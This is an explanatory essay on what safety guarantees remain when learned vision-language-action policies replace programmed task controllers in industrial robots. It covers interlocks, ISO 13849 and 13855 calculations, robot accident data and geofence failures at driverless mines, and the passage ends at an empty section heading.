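# What is lost when rule-based industrial autonomy is replaced by learned generalist policies?

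## Programmed machines and learned generalist policies

An industrial robot is a computer-controlled machine, most often a jointed arm, that handles parts or tools in a factory or warehouse or on a work site. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted five million at work in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed each year. For most of the machine's history, engineers have specified in advance where the arm goes, in what order, and what has to be true before each move.

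Since about 2023, a second way of running robots has grown out of the neural networks that caption pictures and answer questions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs robot motion. The network learns the steps from recorded examples, without anyone programming them. In robotics, a *policy* is any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A VLA is called a *generalist policy* because one network can serve many tasks and often several kinds of robot.

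The *task controller* is whatever determines what the machine does next, whether that is a written program or a VLA.

### The programmed stack

A cell is the fenced-off floor space around one robot. In a hypothetical cell, an arm lifts metal brackets off a conveyor and sets them into a fixture, the clamp that holds a part still for the next operation. The arm works alone most of the day, but a few times each shift a worker opens the gate and comes in to clear a jam or clean the fixture.

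Traditionally, this cell runs on a *programmed stack*, a control system in which engineers specify behaviour as rules, planned paths and explicit modes. The first of its four layers is the sensors. A light barrier at the end of the conveyor detects when a bracket has arrived, a switch in the fixture detects whether the clamp is open, and an encoder in each joint of the arm measures that joint's angle. Some cells add a camera, whose software returns a few numbers, such as the bracket's position and rotation on the belt.

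The program that takes in those signals often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. In the bracket cell, the program might wait until the light barrier detects a part, then check that the fixture is empty and the clamp is open. It would then move the robot to point A above the belt, lower it, close the gripper, confirm the grip, move to point B, release the part and close the clamp. If a check fails, the program switches to a fault mode and a lamp comes on. Where obstacles vary, a planner computes a new path from a geometric model that an engineer supplied. This layer decides the task, so it is the task controller.

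The motion controller comes next and has no information about brackets. It turns "move to point B" into a stream of joint positions and drives the motors so that the arm follows them, within set limits on speed and acceleration.

The safety controller is separate from all of this. It has its own inputs, such as a switch on the gate and the emergency-stop buttons, and its own means of cutting power to the motors. It protects the worker by carrying out *safety functions*, which are functions whose failure could immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens. A mistake in the task program can drop a bracket or drive the gripper into the fixture, but if the engineers have separated the two systems properly, it cannot keep the arm moving while the gate is open. The German automation company Siemens makes the same separation when it sells AI. In slides for an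 April 2026 press conference, Siemens (2026) lists "PLC & Safety" and its "Industrial AI Suite" as separate items.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Physical Intelligence built a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe it running on wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. The same mechanism applies in factories, and Physical Intelligence now offers later models for industrial work.

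Each cycle begins with the current camera images and joint angles, plus an instruction such as "put away the dishes". The software cuts every image into small patches, and a neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. A lookup table does the same for the words. The software rounds the joint angles to discrete values and handles them as text. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then processes all these lists together as one long sequence, so the word "dishes" can affect how the network treats the patch that shows a plate.

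Output comes in two stages. First the model writes a short subtask in words, for example "pick up the plate". Then it computes motion for that subtask. Let $o_t$ stand for the images and joint angles at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next stretch of actions. Black and colleagues write the split as

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell).$$

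The factor that produces the motion does not contain $\ell$, so the original instruction affects the arm only through the subtask text. Suppose an operator tells a VLA of this design to move the brackets and never to touch the fixture while the clamp is closed. If the generated subtask is "place the bracket in the fixture", the condition about the clamp is lost before the network computes any movement.

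A smaller set of weights, the "action expert", generates the motion. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps, using the images and the subtask each time, until they form a usable movement. This technique, flow matching, is closely related to the one many image generators use. Each run produces a *chunk*, a sequence of consecutive actions. For π0.5, an action is a set of 18 or 19 numbers that give target poses for the arms, grippers and lifting torso, and target velocities for the wheels. The robot carries out 50 actions per second.

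*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes chunking as a compromise in which the policy produces chunks one after another but generates all the actions within a chunk in parallel. This makes the motion more stable and saves computing time. However, if the robot plays a whole chunk before the next call to the policy, it cannot react to anything its cameras pick up in the meantime. At 50 actions per second, a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second. Some designs run a faster inner loop. Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, pairs a slow network for goals with a fast one that outputs actions 200 times a second.

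Only simple controllers sit between π0.5 and the motors. They push each joint toward its target in proportion to the remaining error and damp the movement, "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection". That was a research robot, and a factory integrator could add more between the network and the motors. Even so, one network has replaced the program, the planner and the part of motion control that lays out the path.

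As for where the behaviour comes from, Physical Intelligence started with a vision-language model already trained on web images and text, and trained it further in two rounds. The basic recipe is imitation. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the actions recorded in demonstrations become as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right].$$

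The first training round ran for 280,000 steps. It combined about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes with recordings from fixed arms, laboratory tasks on other robots, hand-labelled subtasks, and web data such as captions and questions about pictures. The mobile housework recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples. The second round ran for another 80,000 steps and added the action expert. It limited the robot data to recordings from homes and kept only successful episodes below a set length. It also added sessions in which people told the robot which subtask to do next.

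The full training objective in the paper is the sum of two errors, one for predicted text and one for predicted motion. It has no term for collisions, contact forces or forbidden areas. If the demonstrators kept the gripper clear of people, the trained robot will probably do the same in similar scenes, but no explicit rule requires it to.

The advantage of this kind of training is breadth. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that none of the data covered. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. Results got significantly worse when the researchers left out the recordings from other kinds of robot, so experience from one robot evidently helps a different robot in another place.

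The firm can replace the task controller in the bracket cell with a learned policy. An operator steers the arm by remote control through a set of bracket transfers while cameras record. The firm then fine-tunes a ready-made VLA on the recordings, meaning that it continues the model's training on its own data, and runs the result with the instruction "move the brackets from the conveyor to the fixture". The new controller has no list of steps, no points A and B, and no line that checks the clamp. The arm may well still wait for an open clamp, because an open clamp looks different from a closed one and the operator always waited for an open one in the demonstrations, but no line of code requires it to. The gate switch, the safety controller and the power cut-off can stay unchanged.

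### Why firms want the change

Every new part costs money in a programmed cell. If a rubber hose replaces a bracket, somebody has to teach new points, adjust the vision software, perhaps design a new gripper, and test everything. Xu and colleagues cite the brittleness of traditional modular pipelines as one reason researchers turned to vision-language-action models. Machine Design's *Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds*, written after a visit to the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, gives the example of fabric. Siemens is developing AI to let an existing robot work out how to grasp the material and how much force to use, instead of designing a new gripper for it.

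Other work has never been programmed because it varies too much for anyone to write a program for it. The Siemens slides give the aim as "Automate what has not been automated before." One example is incoming goods. Electronic components arrive on reels packed in boxes, and somebody has to open the boxes and take the reels out. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Physical AI automatisiert unberechenbare Wareneingänge bei Siemens* ("Physical AI automates unpredictable incoming goods at Siemens") reports that about 5.3 million reels arrive across Siemens each year in some 600,000 packages.

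Setting up a new task can also be quick. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a two-armed robot from the manufacturer Almond that deburred spacers (removed the rough edges from small metal parts) using a model that took the team four days of iteration. Most customers follow the same routine of collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it on the robot, and using the failures to decide which data to collect next.

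### Where deployment stood in late 2026

Some learned policies were already in commercial use. On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a public beta of a service that lets firms upload their data, fine-tune the company's models and run them from its cloud. One use on show is a driverless wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah, which the company describes as a real commercial deployment. Most of the robots on show ran on cloud-hosted models, and some had trouble with the network connection. The service has only a handful of early users, but a small firm can now use it to control a machine with a VLA without training one from scratch.

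At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025. Salvador reports more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW installed additional safety barriers and partitions, as a factory would have done to protect people from a programmed robot.

The Erlangen factory ran a shorter trial with a wheeled humanoid called HMND 01, made by the British company Humanoid. For two weeks the robot placed crates on a conveyor and set them down where human colleagues took over. Siemens, in *humanoids loading crates robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks*, reports 60 crates an hour, two crate sizes and more than eight hours of operation a day. In an announcement of 16 April 2026, Siemens (2026) described the work as testing. The robot was meant to work with other plant systems, and a Siemens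 press text says the company supplies the links between robot and PLC, along with fleet management and the plant's communication networks.

Speed and running time are easier to achieve than a high success rate. A robot that handles 60 crates an hour handles 480 in eight hours. If it succeeds with 99 in 100, somebody has to sort out about five crates a day, and if it succeeds with 90 in 100, 48. Each failure gives a person a reason to approach the machine, so the task controller's success rate affects safety even where a separate controller provides the protection.

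The reel-unpacking robots were at an earlier stage. On 26 November 2026, *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026) reported that Siemens "is developing" them. The largest number reported comes from a plan by GXO, a logistics company, and Apptronik, which makes the humanoid Apollo, to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into warehouses over four years. According to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), expanded trials will begin in 2027. The two firms will assess each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, and the rollout will follow only if the robots meet them.

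Carefully scored success rates for learned policies are available only from outside the factory. In September 2026 Figure tested its model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robots had never entered. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) of tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained on the same task data, but without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%.

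*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that there was no partial credit, that a tidying trial counted only if all 13 to 15 toys were put away, and that a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. The robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new to them. The π0.5 scores do give partial credit, with about 50% for putting half the dishes in the sink, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

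An average of 56% on household tasks does not by itself rule such a model out for industry, because each task requires many smaller steps to succeed. If tidying 14 toys matched that average, and each toy were an independent attempt, the chance of success per toy would be about 96%. On a line that runs 60 cycles an hour, that rate would still mean two or three failures every hour. A model fine-tuned for bracket transfer in a fixed cell should do better, since that job is far narrower than tidying a stranger's living room, but only a trial in that cell could show how much better.

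All of these figures measure how often the task gets done. The engineer who built the programmed bracket cell could also give evidence that the arm stops when the gate opens, stays inside a given volume, and never places a bracket against a closed clamp, and that the machine on the floor behaves like the one that passed the test. Some of these claims depended entirely on the task program, while others didn't depend on it at all. Which claims about the machine can its builder no longer support once a learned policy replaces that program?

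## Interlocks that do not depend on the task program

The builder of the bracket cell can still support the claim that the arm stops when the gate opens, because the stop never depended on the task program.

A *safety guarantee* consists of a claim, the assumptions it depends on, and evidence for both. For the gate, the claim might be that nobody who walks in can reach the arm while it is still moving. This assumes that people walk at an ordinary pace, that they use the gate instead of climbing the fence, and that the brakes still work as well as they did in the acceptance test. The evidence includes circuit diagrams, component failure data, stopping-time measurements and an inspection of the fence.

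ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place light curtains and similar devices, explicitly excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, and material that the machine throws out (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2024). Following it gives a builder a guarantee about people who walk up to the arm, but not about a bracket that flies out of the gripper.

Reliability is how consistently a thing does its job over time. An interlock with a loose switch that stops the arm twenty times a day for no reason is unreliable, but it still protects the worker. A robot can also run for a year without hurting anyone because nobody stepped into its path. A builder can learn little about rare failures from a good average. A policy that places 99 out of 100 brackets correctly has a 99% success rate whether it sets the last one down slightly crooked or swings it into the fence.

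### From the gate switch to the motors

An *interlock* is a safety function that blocks or stops a hazardous motion unless a measured condition holds. In the bracket cell, the condition is a closed gate. The gate switch has two separate contacts, each with its own wire to the safety controller. Where people pass parts in and out all day, a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams across the opening, often replaces the gate. It has two outputs that switch off when something blocks a beam.

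When the worker opens the gate, both contacts open, and either one alone can trigger the stop, so a single stuck contact doesn't leave the worker unprotected. If only one opens, the safety controller treats the mismatch as a fault and blocks any restart until somebody repairs it. On the output side, two switching elements can each cut the power that produces torque in the motors, and the controller checks both for sticking. Many arms brake under control first and lose power once they stand still.

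Closing the gate does not restart the arm, since somebody may still be standing behind the fixture. The worker has to leave, close the gate, press a reset button outside the fence and then give a separate start command. Nobody inside the cell should be able to reach that button. Under the new ISO 13855, designers must calculate the button's distance from the danger zone, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also has clauses on interlocking devices, protective stops and restart in its first part, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics* (2025).

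The safety controller needs nothing from the task controller to do any of this. If the gate is open, the motors will not turn, even if a VLA keeps producing 50 actions a second. *Independence* here means that no fault in the task controller, and no command from it, can prevent or delay the stop. This requires the safety controller to have its own processor as well as its own inputs and power cut-off. The designer also has to look for *common-cause failures*, in which one fault, such as water in a cabinet that houses both channels, disables two protections that were counted as separate. Giving an AI permission to mute the light curtain would end the independence altogether.

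Restarting raises one new problem. A written program resumes at a known step, but the software around a VLA may still hold a chunk of actions from before the stop, when the scene looked different. The integrator, the firm that assembles the cell, should make sure the software discards those actions.

### What a dangerous failure rate covers

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions by *performance level*, from PL a (the lowest) to PL e. Each level corresponds to a range of *dangerous failure rates*, abbreviated PFH. The German accident insurers' association, in DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) ("Amendment of DIN EN ISO 13849-1"), defines PFH as the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour. For PL d the range is

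$$10^{-7} \le \mathrm{PFH} < 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}.$$

At the upper end, a cell that runs 6,000 hours a year would have 0.006 dangerous failures a year, or one in about 167 years. The owner of 1,000 such cells should expect six a year. After a dangerous failure, the arm would keep moving if the gate opened, so an injury also requires someone to enter before anybody notices the fault.

Engineers calculate the rate because measuring it on a running machine would take millions of hours. The calculation uses component failure data, the structure of the circuit, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the effect of common-cause failures. The result covers random hardware faults in the safety function, such as a relay that sticks or a transistor that fails. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, the companion document on calculation methods, calls these the "quantifiable aspects" of the performance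 level.

By contrast, a mistake in the safety controller's program is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions recur and cannot be predicted from component data. The 2023 edition of the standard, ISO (2023), covers systematic failures under a separate heading. The number also doesn't account for a light curtain mounted too close to the arm, a switch that somebody taped shut, or a hazard for which nobody specified a safety function.

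ISO 10218, rather than ISO 13849-1, sets the level that a robot's safety functions need. Its older edition required PL d for all safety functions, along with category 3, a circuit structure in which no single fault removes the protection. The 2025 edition largely drops this requirement, according to *The new standards for industrial robots* by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells machine-safety software. It now lists a default level for each function, and a designer who wants a different level has to carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. A protective stop, such as one triggered by an open gate, has a default of PL d. The emergency stop needs only PL c, which makes sense because it is a complementary measure rather than the primary protection, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*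 (2026) gives PL b for a separate class of very weak robots.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts of the new ISO 10218 as harmonised standards. A machine built to these standards is now legally presumed to meet the EU requirements they cover.

A policy that places 99 of 100 brackets correctly, at 60 brackets an hour, fails about 0.6 times an hour. That rate can't be compared directly with the interlock's $10^{-6}$ failures an hour, because a dropped bracket and a failed interlock are different events. But nobody has shown that a VLA stops for people a million times more reliably than it places brackets, and a separate interlock removes the need to show it.

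### How far from the arm the light curtain must stand

An interlock that works perfectly still fails to protect anyone if the worker reaches the arm before it has stopped. ISO 13855 therefore sets a minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula as

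$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z.$$

$K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm or 1,600 mm/s for walking. $T$ is the time from when the beams are interrupted until the danger has ended, including the response time of the safety devices, the braking time of the machine and a tolerance. A builder who measures $T$ uses the highest of ten readings. $D_{DS}$ is how far a hand or arm can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts, and $Z$ covers additional allowances, such as for measurement error.

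Suppose the bracket cell has an upright light curtain that reliably detects objects 50 mm thick or more, and that the whole stop takes 0.3 seconds. For detection sizes above 40 mm and up to 55 mm, DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the reach through the curtain as $12(d_e - 40) + 208$ mm, where $d_e$ is the detection size. That comes to 328 mm. If $Z$ is zero, the first calculation uses the faster speed:

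$$S = 2000 \times 0.3 + 328 = 928\ \text{mm}.$$

Because the result exceeds 500 mm, the standard permits the walking speed instead:

$$S = 1600 \times 0.3 + 328 = 808\ \text{mm}.$$

The curtain must stand at least 808 mm from the nearest point where the arm could hurt someone. A coarser curtain with a detection size of 70 mm could let a person's whole outstretched arm through before it reacts, so the allowance for reach rises to 850 mm and the distance to 1,330 mm. Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the distance.

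A person running at 3 metres per second would cover the 808 mm in 0.27 seconds and arrive while the arm was still moving. The standard explicitly excludes runners, so the calculation is still valid, but the builder has to make sure nobody has a reason to run there.

### The argument that nothing is lost

An engineer could now argue that a learned policy takes nothing away from the safety of the cell:

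1. Safety functions are what protect people.
2. These functions are independent of the task controller.
3. The new design replaces only the task controller.

If all of these premises are true, the worker is as safe as before, however erratically the VLA behaves. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey of the risks of these models, treats a similar question as central to their use in manufacturing, namely whether safety-certified control layers can constrain the model's decisions. The argument is largely right for the fenced bracket cell, but how far it extends to other machines depends on how much each premise leaves out.

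### Deaths and injuries around conventional robots

Robots with ordinary programs and safety equipment have killed and injured people. The first death in the United States came in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found the body for half an hour. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in national records for those 26 years. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 involved a robot hitting the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four happened during maintenance. Where the record described the maintenance, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

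Injuries are much more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The main injuries were finger amputations and fractures. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019. About 46% happened during operation, typically when someone removed debris without stopping the robot properly or dealt with another irregularity, and 43% happened during maintenance. The study attributes 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. That label can hide a design problem, because some people will reach in if doing so takes ten seconds and a proper stop halts production for ten minutes.

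Ohio's figures are more encouraging. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, even though the number of robots probably rose. The researchers suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, but claims data alone can't separate the effect of the standards from that of better machines or changes in Ohio's industry. Only one claim was for a death, which is probably an undercount because large employers can insure themselves and most of the deaths in Layne's national data were at large employers.

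None of these studies measures injuries per robot or per hour of exposure, and none isolates learned policies, so they can't show whether a VLA would make a cell more or less dangerous. They do show that people get hurt near robots that still have power, and that people are often there because something has gone wrong with the task. Layne recommends guarding and a complete power shutdown for non-routine work. These measures depend on people following procedures as well as on circuits. So safety functions are only part of what protects people, and a task controller that fails less often protects them too.

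Suppose workers enter the bracket cell five times a day, with a tiny chance each time that the interlock has already failed. If a less dependable policy raises the number of visits to 50 a day, the expected number of unprotected visits rises tenfold, even though the interlock's dangerous failure rate stays the same.

### Harm that a stop does not prevent

A robot can injure people without its arm reaching them. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* reports that 24 workers went to hospital and more than 50 received treatment on site. Stopping the robot after the puncture would not have reversed the release. The article attributes the injuries to a safety system that did not account for what the robot was carrying, and argues that a site-specific risk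 assessment would have caught the gap.

Conventional automation had this weakness long before VLAs. But the old program in the bracket cell could only pick up brackets, so the integrator could list what might go wrong with a bracket. A generalist policy might pick up a can of solvent left on the conveyor, or respond to an instruction that nobody considered when assessing the cell. ISO 10218-1 deals with hazards from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the limits of both are hard to define if the intended use is whatever the operator types.

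Risk assessments have had gaps even for known tasks. Lee and colleagues reviewed three assessments from Korean factories. The three listed 70 hazards in total, but none considered the psychological or personal factors that the study found behind about two-thirds of accidents. An integrator can keep the assessment manageable by limiting a VLA to a short list of objects and instructions, but every restriction removes some of the flexibility the firm bought the model for.

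The object also matters where people work next to a robot without a fence. ISO 10218 permits some contact there if force and pressure stay below set limits. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits are especially important for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. The safety controller can cap the arm's force, but it usually cannot detect whether the gripper is holding a rubber hose or a piece of sheet metal. The same force on a thin edge produces far more pressure. A test that the integrator passed with the hose therefore does not show that the robot is safe with the sheet metal, and a generalist policy may handle both.

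### Where independence is incomplete

The gate circuit can be completely separate from the VLA and still rely on numbers that came from the old task. The 808 mm distance is based on the arm stopping within 0.3 seconds. An arm generally takes longer to stop when it moves faster, carries more weight or stretches further out. With a fixed program, the integrator can measure the stop at the worst point of a known path, but a learned policy has no fixed path. If the policy could produce a motion that takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the required distance would be 1,128 mm, and the existing curtain would be 320 mm too close even though every component worked.

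There are two sound ways to deal with this. The integrator can measure the stop at the greatest speed, load and reach the hardware allows and move the curtain back accordingly, which takes up more floor space. Alternatively, the safety controller can enforce limits that the VLA cannot change, which makes the robot slower. This second option requires no new invention, because ISO 10218-1 lists speed monitoring and limits on stopping time and distance among its safety functions.

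The physical setup often changes along with the task controller. BMW kept people away from its humanoid with extra barriers, but much of the appeal of general-purpose robots is that they can move around and work near people. Taking down the fence removes a protection, and an arm on wheels can create a hazard wherever it goes. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on someone. The old cell's gate interlock gives no assurance against these hazards, and ISO 10218-1 excludes hazards from the mobility of an arm on a driverless truck.

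### Frequent stops and the temptation to bypass them

A safety function that stops production too often gives people a reason to defeat it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of learned models in industry, cites discussions of overly cautious stops that reduce efficiency. DGUV studied how test subjects behaved around a detection zone, with some of them working alongside a robot in virtual reality. Cautious people kept extra distance from the zone. Others optimised their routes and accepted that they would sometimes trigger it, as long as they lost little output. A badly shaped zone causes more unwanted stops, which DGUV treats as an incentive for manipulation.

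Neither source reports how often workers bypass safety equipment, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism also applies to programmed robots. A learned policy would increase bypassing if it often drifted towards a monitored limit or needed frequent help, and could reduce it if it jammed less than the program it replaced. DGUV's remedy is to fit the zone closely to the hazard and mark it clearly, so that people can work without triggering it. That is easier when the arm's movements are predictable.

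### Whether the existing standards still fit

EHS Today argues that AI may choose a robot's route but must never decide whether the robot stops for a worker. The safety layer should follow defined, verifiable logic and keep working when the navigation system misreads a scene. This is sensible advice for the bracket cell, and it is easy to follow because the gate switch already exists.

Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that the standards have fallen behind because they are organised around the robot cell, and a fixed cage becomes a bottleneck once robots move around and change tasks. Sharif wants protective zones that grow and shrink in real time as robots and people move, and would rather combine several cheaper sensors than buy expensive safety-rated parts. Sharif founded 3Laws, which sells robot safety software, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

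Sharif also wants a deterministic core that behaves predictably when AI perception fails. The two differ over how much of the protection can depend on software that tracks a changing scene, and Sharif understates what the standards already allow. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes distances that change as the machine moves, and ISO 10218 covers robots that slow down or stop as people approach. Cheaper sensors are also acceptable in principle, but the builder must still show that the complete safety function meets the required performance level. The case for new rules is much stronger for legged robots, because ISO's standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance was still a working draft in January 2026.

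## Geofences and the limits of a permitted area

The engineer who built the bracket cell could also show that the arm stays inside a given volume. The base of the arm doesn't move, so the joint angles determine where the rest of it is. Machines that drive around a site need a comparable limit, usually a *geofence*, a boundary in coordinates that software or hardware prevents the machine from crossing.

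A geofence restricts only the machine. A steel fence also keeps people out and works without power, but a person can walk across a geofence without noticing it. A speed zone limits how fast a machine may drive in an area, but not where it goes. A planned route is the specific line a machine is to follow, and one geofence can contain thousands of possible routes.

### How a geofence stops a machine

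The computer that enforces the boundary needs a map of it, an estimate of the machine's position and speed, and a way to apply the brakes. Outdoors, the estimate usually comes from satellite positioning combined with sensors on the machine. Many times a second, the computer compares the distance left to the boundary with the distance the machine would need to stop. It has to brake as soon as the distance left falls to

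$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the response time before the brakes take effect, $a$ the deceleration and $\varepsilon$ an allowance for position error.

A truck travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with a response time of 1 second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², covers 11.1 metres before it starts to slow down and another 30.9 metres while braking, so it needs about 42 metres to stop. If the position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, the computer has to command braking 44 metres before the boundary. It also has to measure that distance from the corner of the truck that will reach the boundary first, which on a large vehicle may be several metres from the antenna.

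Stopping distance depends heavily on speed, grip and slope. At 20 km/h the same truck stops in about 13 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, stopping from 40 km/h takes about 73 metres. On a dry downhill slope of 7 degrees, gravity cancels about 1.2 m/s² of the braking, and stopping from 40 km/h takes about 88 metres. If the geofence were designed around a stopping distance of 42 metres, the truck would leave the permitted area on the wet road and on the slope, even with perfect positioning and no software errors. The builder therefore has to show that the assumed deceleration holds for the worst load, slope and surface inside the boundary, or have the enforcing computer lower the speed limit where it doesn't.

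### Driverless trucks on mapped roads

Surface mines have run driverless haul trucks for more than ten years, so they are a good place to see how such boundaries perform. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) puts the number in use worldwide at 1,070 in 2022. By July 2025 China alone had 2,090 and Australia 1,024, according to GlobalData figures in Mining Technology.

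In a typical system, the mine surveys its roads and loads them into a digital map. The control room gives a truck a destination, and the control system assigns it a path along the mapped roads. As the truck drives, the system reserves the next stretch of road for it and keeps other driverless trucks out. Screens in crewed vehicles show the reservation as a "permission line". The crewed vehicles broadcast their positions, and the system draws an avoidance zone around each one. The truck brakes if one of these zones cuts into its lane, and it stops if it loses its communications link.

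A truck therefore has a wide boundary around the area where it may work and, inside that, a narrow lane that it may not leave. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, also recommends separating driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, controlling who enters the area, checking survey data, and designing the system to shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. Under the code, an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when communications fail. Mining Monthly has since reported that the regulator was reviewing the code, partly to account for changes in technology.

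### The record at one mine

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the rate of truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90% over four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. The underlying study is *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* by Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), which covers 998 incidents in the mine's safety database.

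Almost the entire fall came in the last year. Per million hours of driving, the mine recorded 589 incidents in the 2014 financial year, 858 in 2015, 724 in 2016, 540 in 2017 and 51 in 2018. Over the whole period, crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, a difference of only about 11%. The paper also gives a combined average of 921, which is higher than the rate for any single year, so the annual and overall figures can't have the same basis. The 90% fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much safer a driverless truck is than a crewed one.

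The study is also limited because it covered one mine with one product, the researchers classified incidents from written descriptions, and some incidents may never have reached the database. Staff had filed many of the driverless incidents under financial impact instead of safety, and the researchers found them only after widening their search.

Pascoe and colleagues counted 136 incidents of driver injury with crewed trucks and three injuries to technicians with driverless ones. The fleets' incident rates imply broadly similar driving time, roughly 585,000 and 499,000 hours. Much of this improvement came from taking the driver out of the cab, where rough roads and heavy loading had hurt backs, shoulders and necks, so any driverless controller would have brought it. The rules did matter for right of way. Crewed trucks failed to give way to a vehicle with priority 74 times, whereas the system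 of reserved road eliminated such breaches between driverless trucks.

Of the 432 incidents involving driverless trucks, 190 were lane breaches, in which a truck drifted out of its assigned path. Wet roads were a common cause, since the trucks could not detect them and relied on people to set lower speed limits. Loss of communications was another, because a truck that lost the network braked at once and often slid out of its lane. In the early stages, trucks also slid out of their lanes when they braked abruptly from 60 km/h on reaching a 20 km/h zone.

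### Wrong coordinates and slippery roads

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also examined 53 short summaries of driverless-truck incidents that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between 2010 and 2021. In ten, trucks lost traction on wet roads. In one of these, an empty truck was descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its programmed path, braked hard and slid into the roadside bank of earth. An initial investigation indicated that somebody had put too much water on the ramp. Engineers concluded from the data that the truck had "operated as designed". That may be true of its software, but the boundary still failed because the road gave less grip for braking than the design assumed.

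In another case, the boundary itself was wrong. Staff had updated it so that a driverless drill rig could move to another part of the blast-hole pattern, and the rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were working. The workers spotted it behind a crewed drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away. Even perfect positioning and brakes would not have prevented this, because the system was enforcing the wrong boundary.

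Similar errors at Jimblebar occurred during routine tasks. Drivers of light vehicles closed off a work area by locking it in the control system, and trucks drove in when a driver forgot to lock it or didn't press the button properly. Heaps of material that nobody had surveyed and added to the map were another hazard. A truck's sensors might detect a heap, but the truck could still reverse into it once a person had cleared the truck to proceed.

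### A turning loop that nobody had marked on the ground

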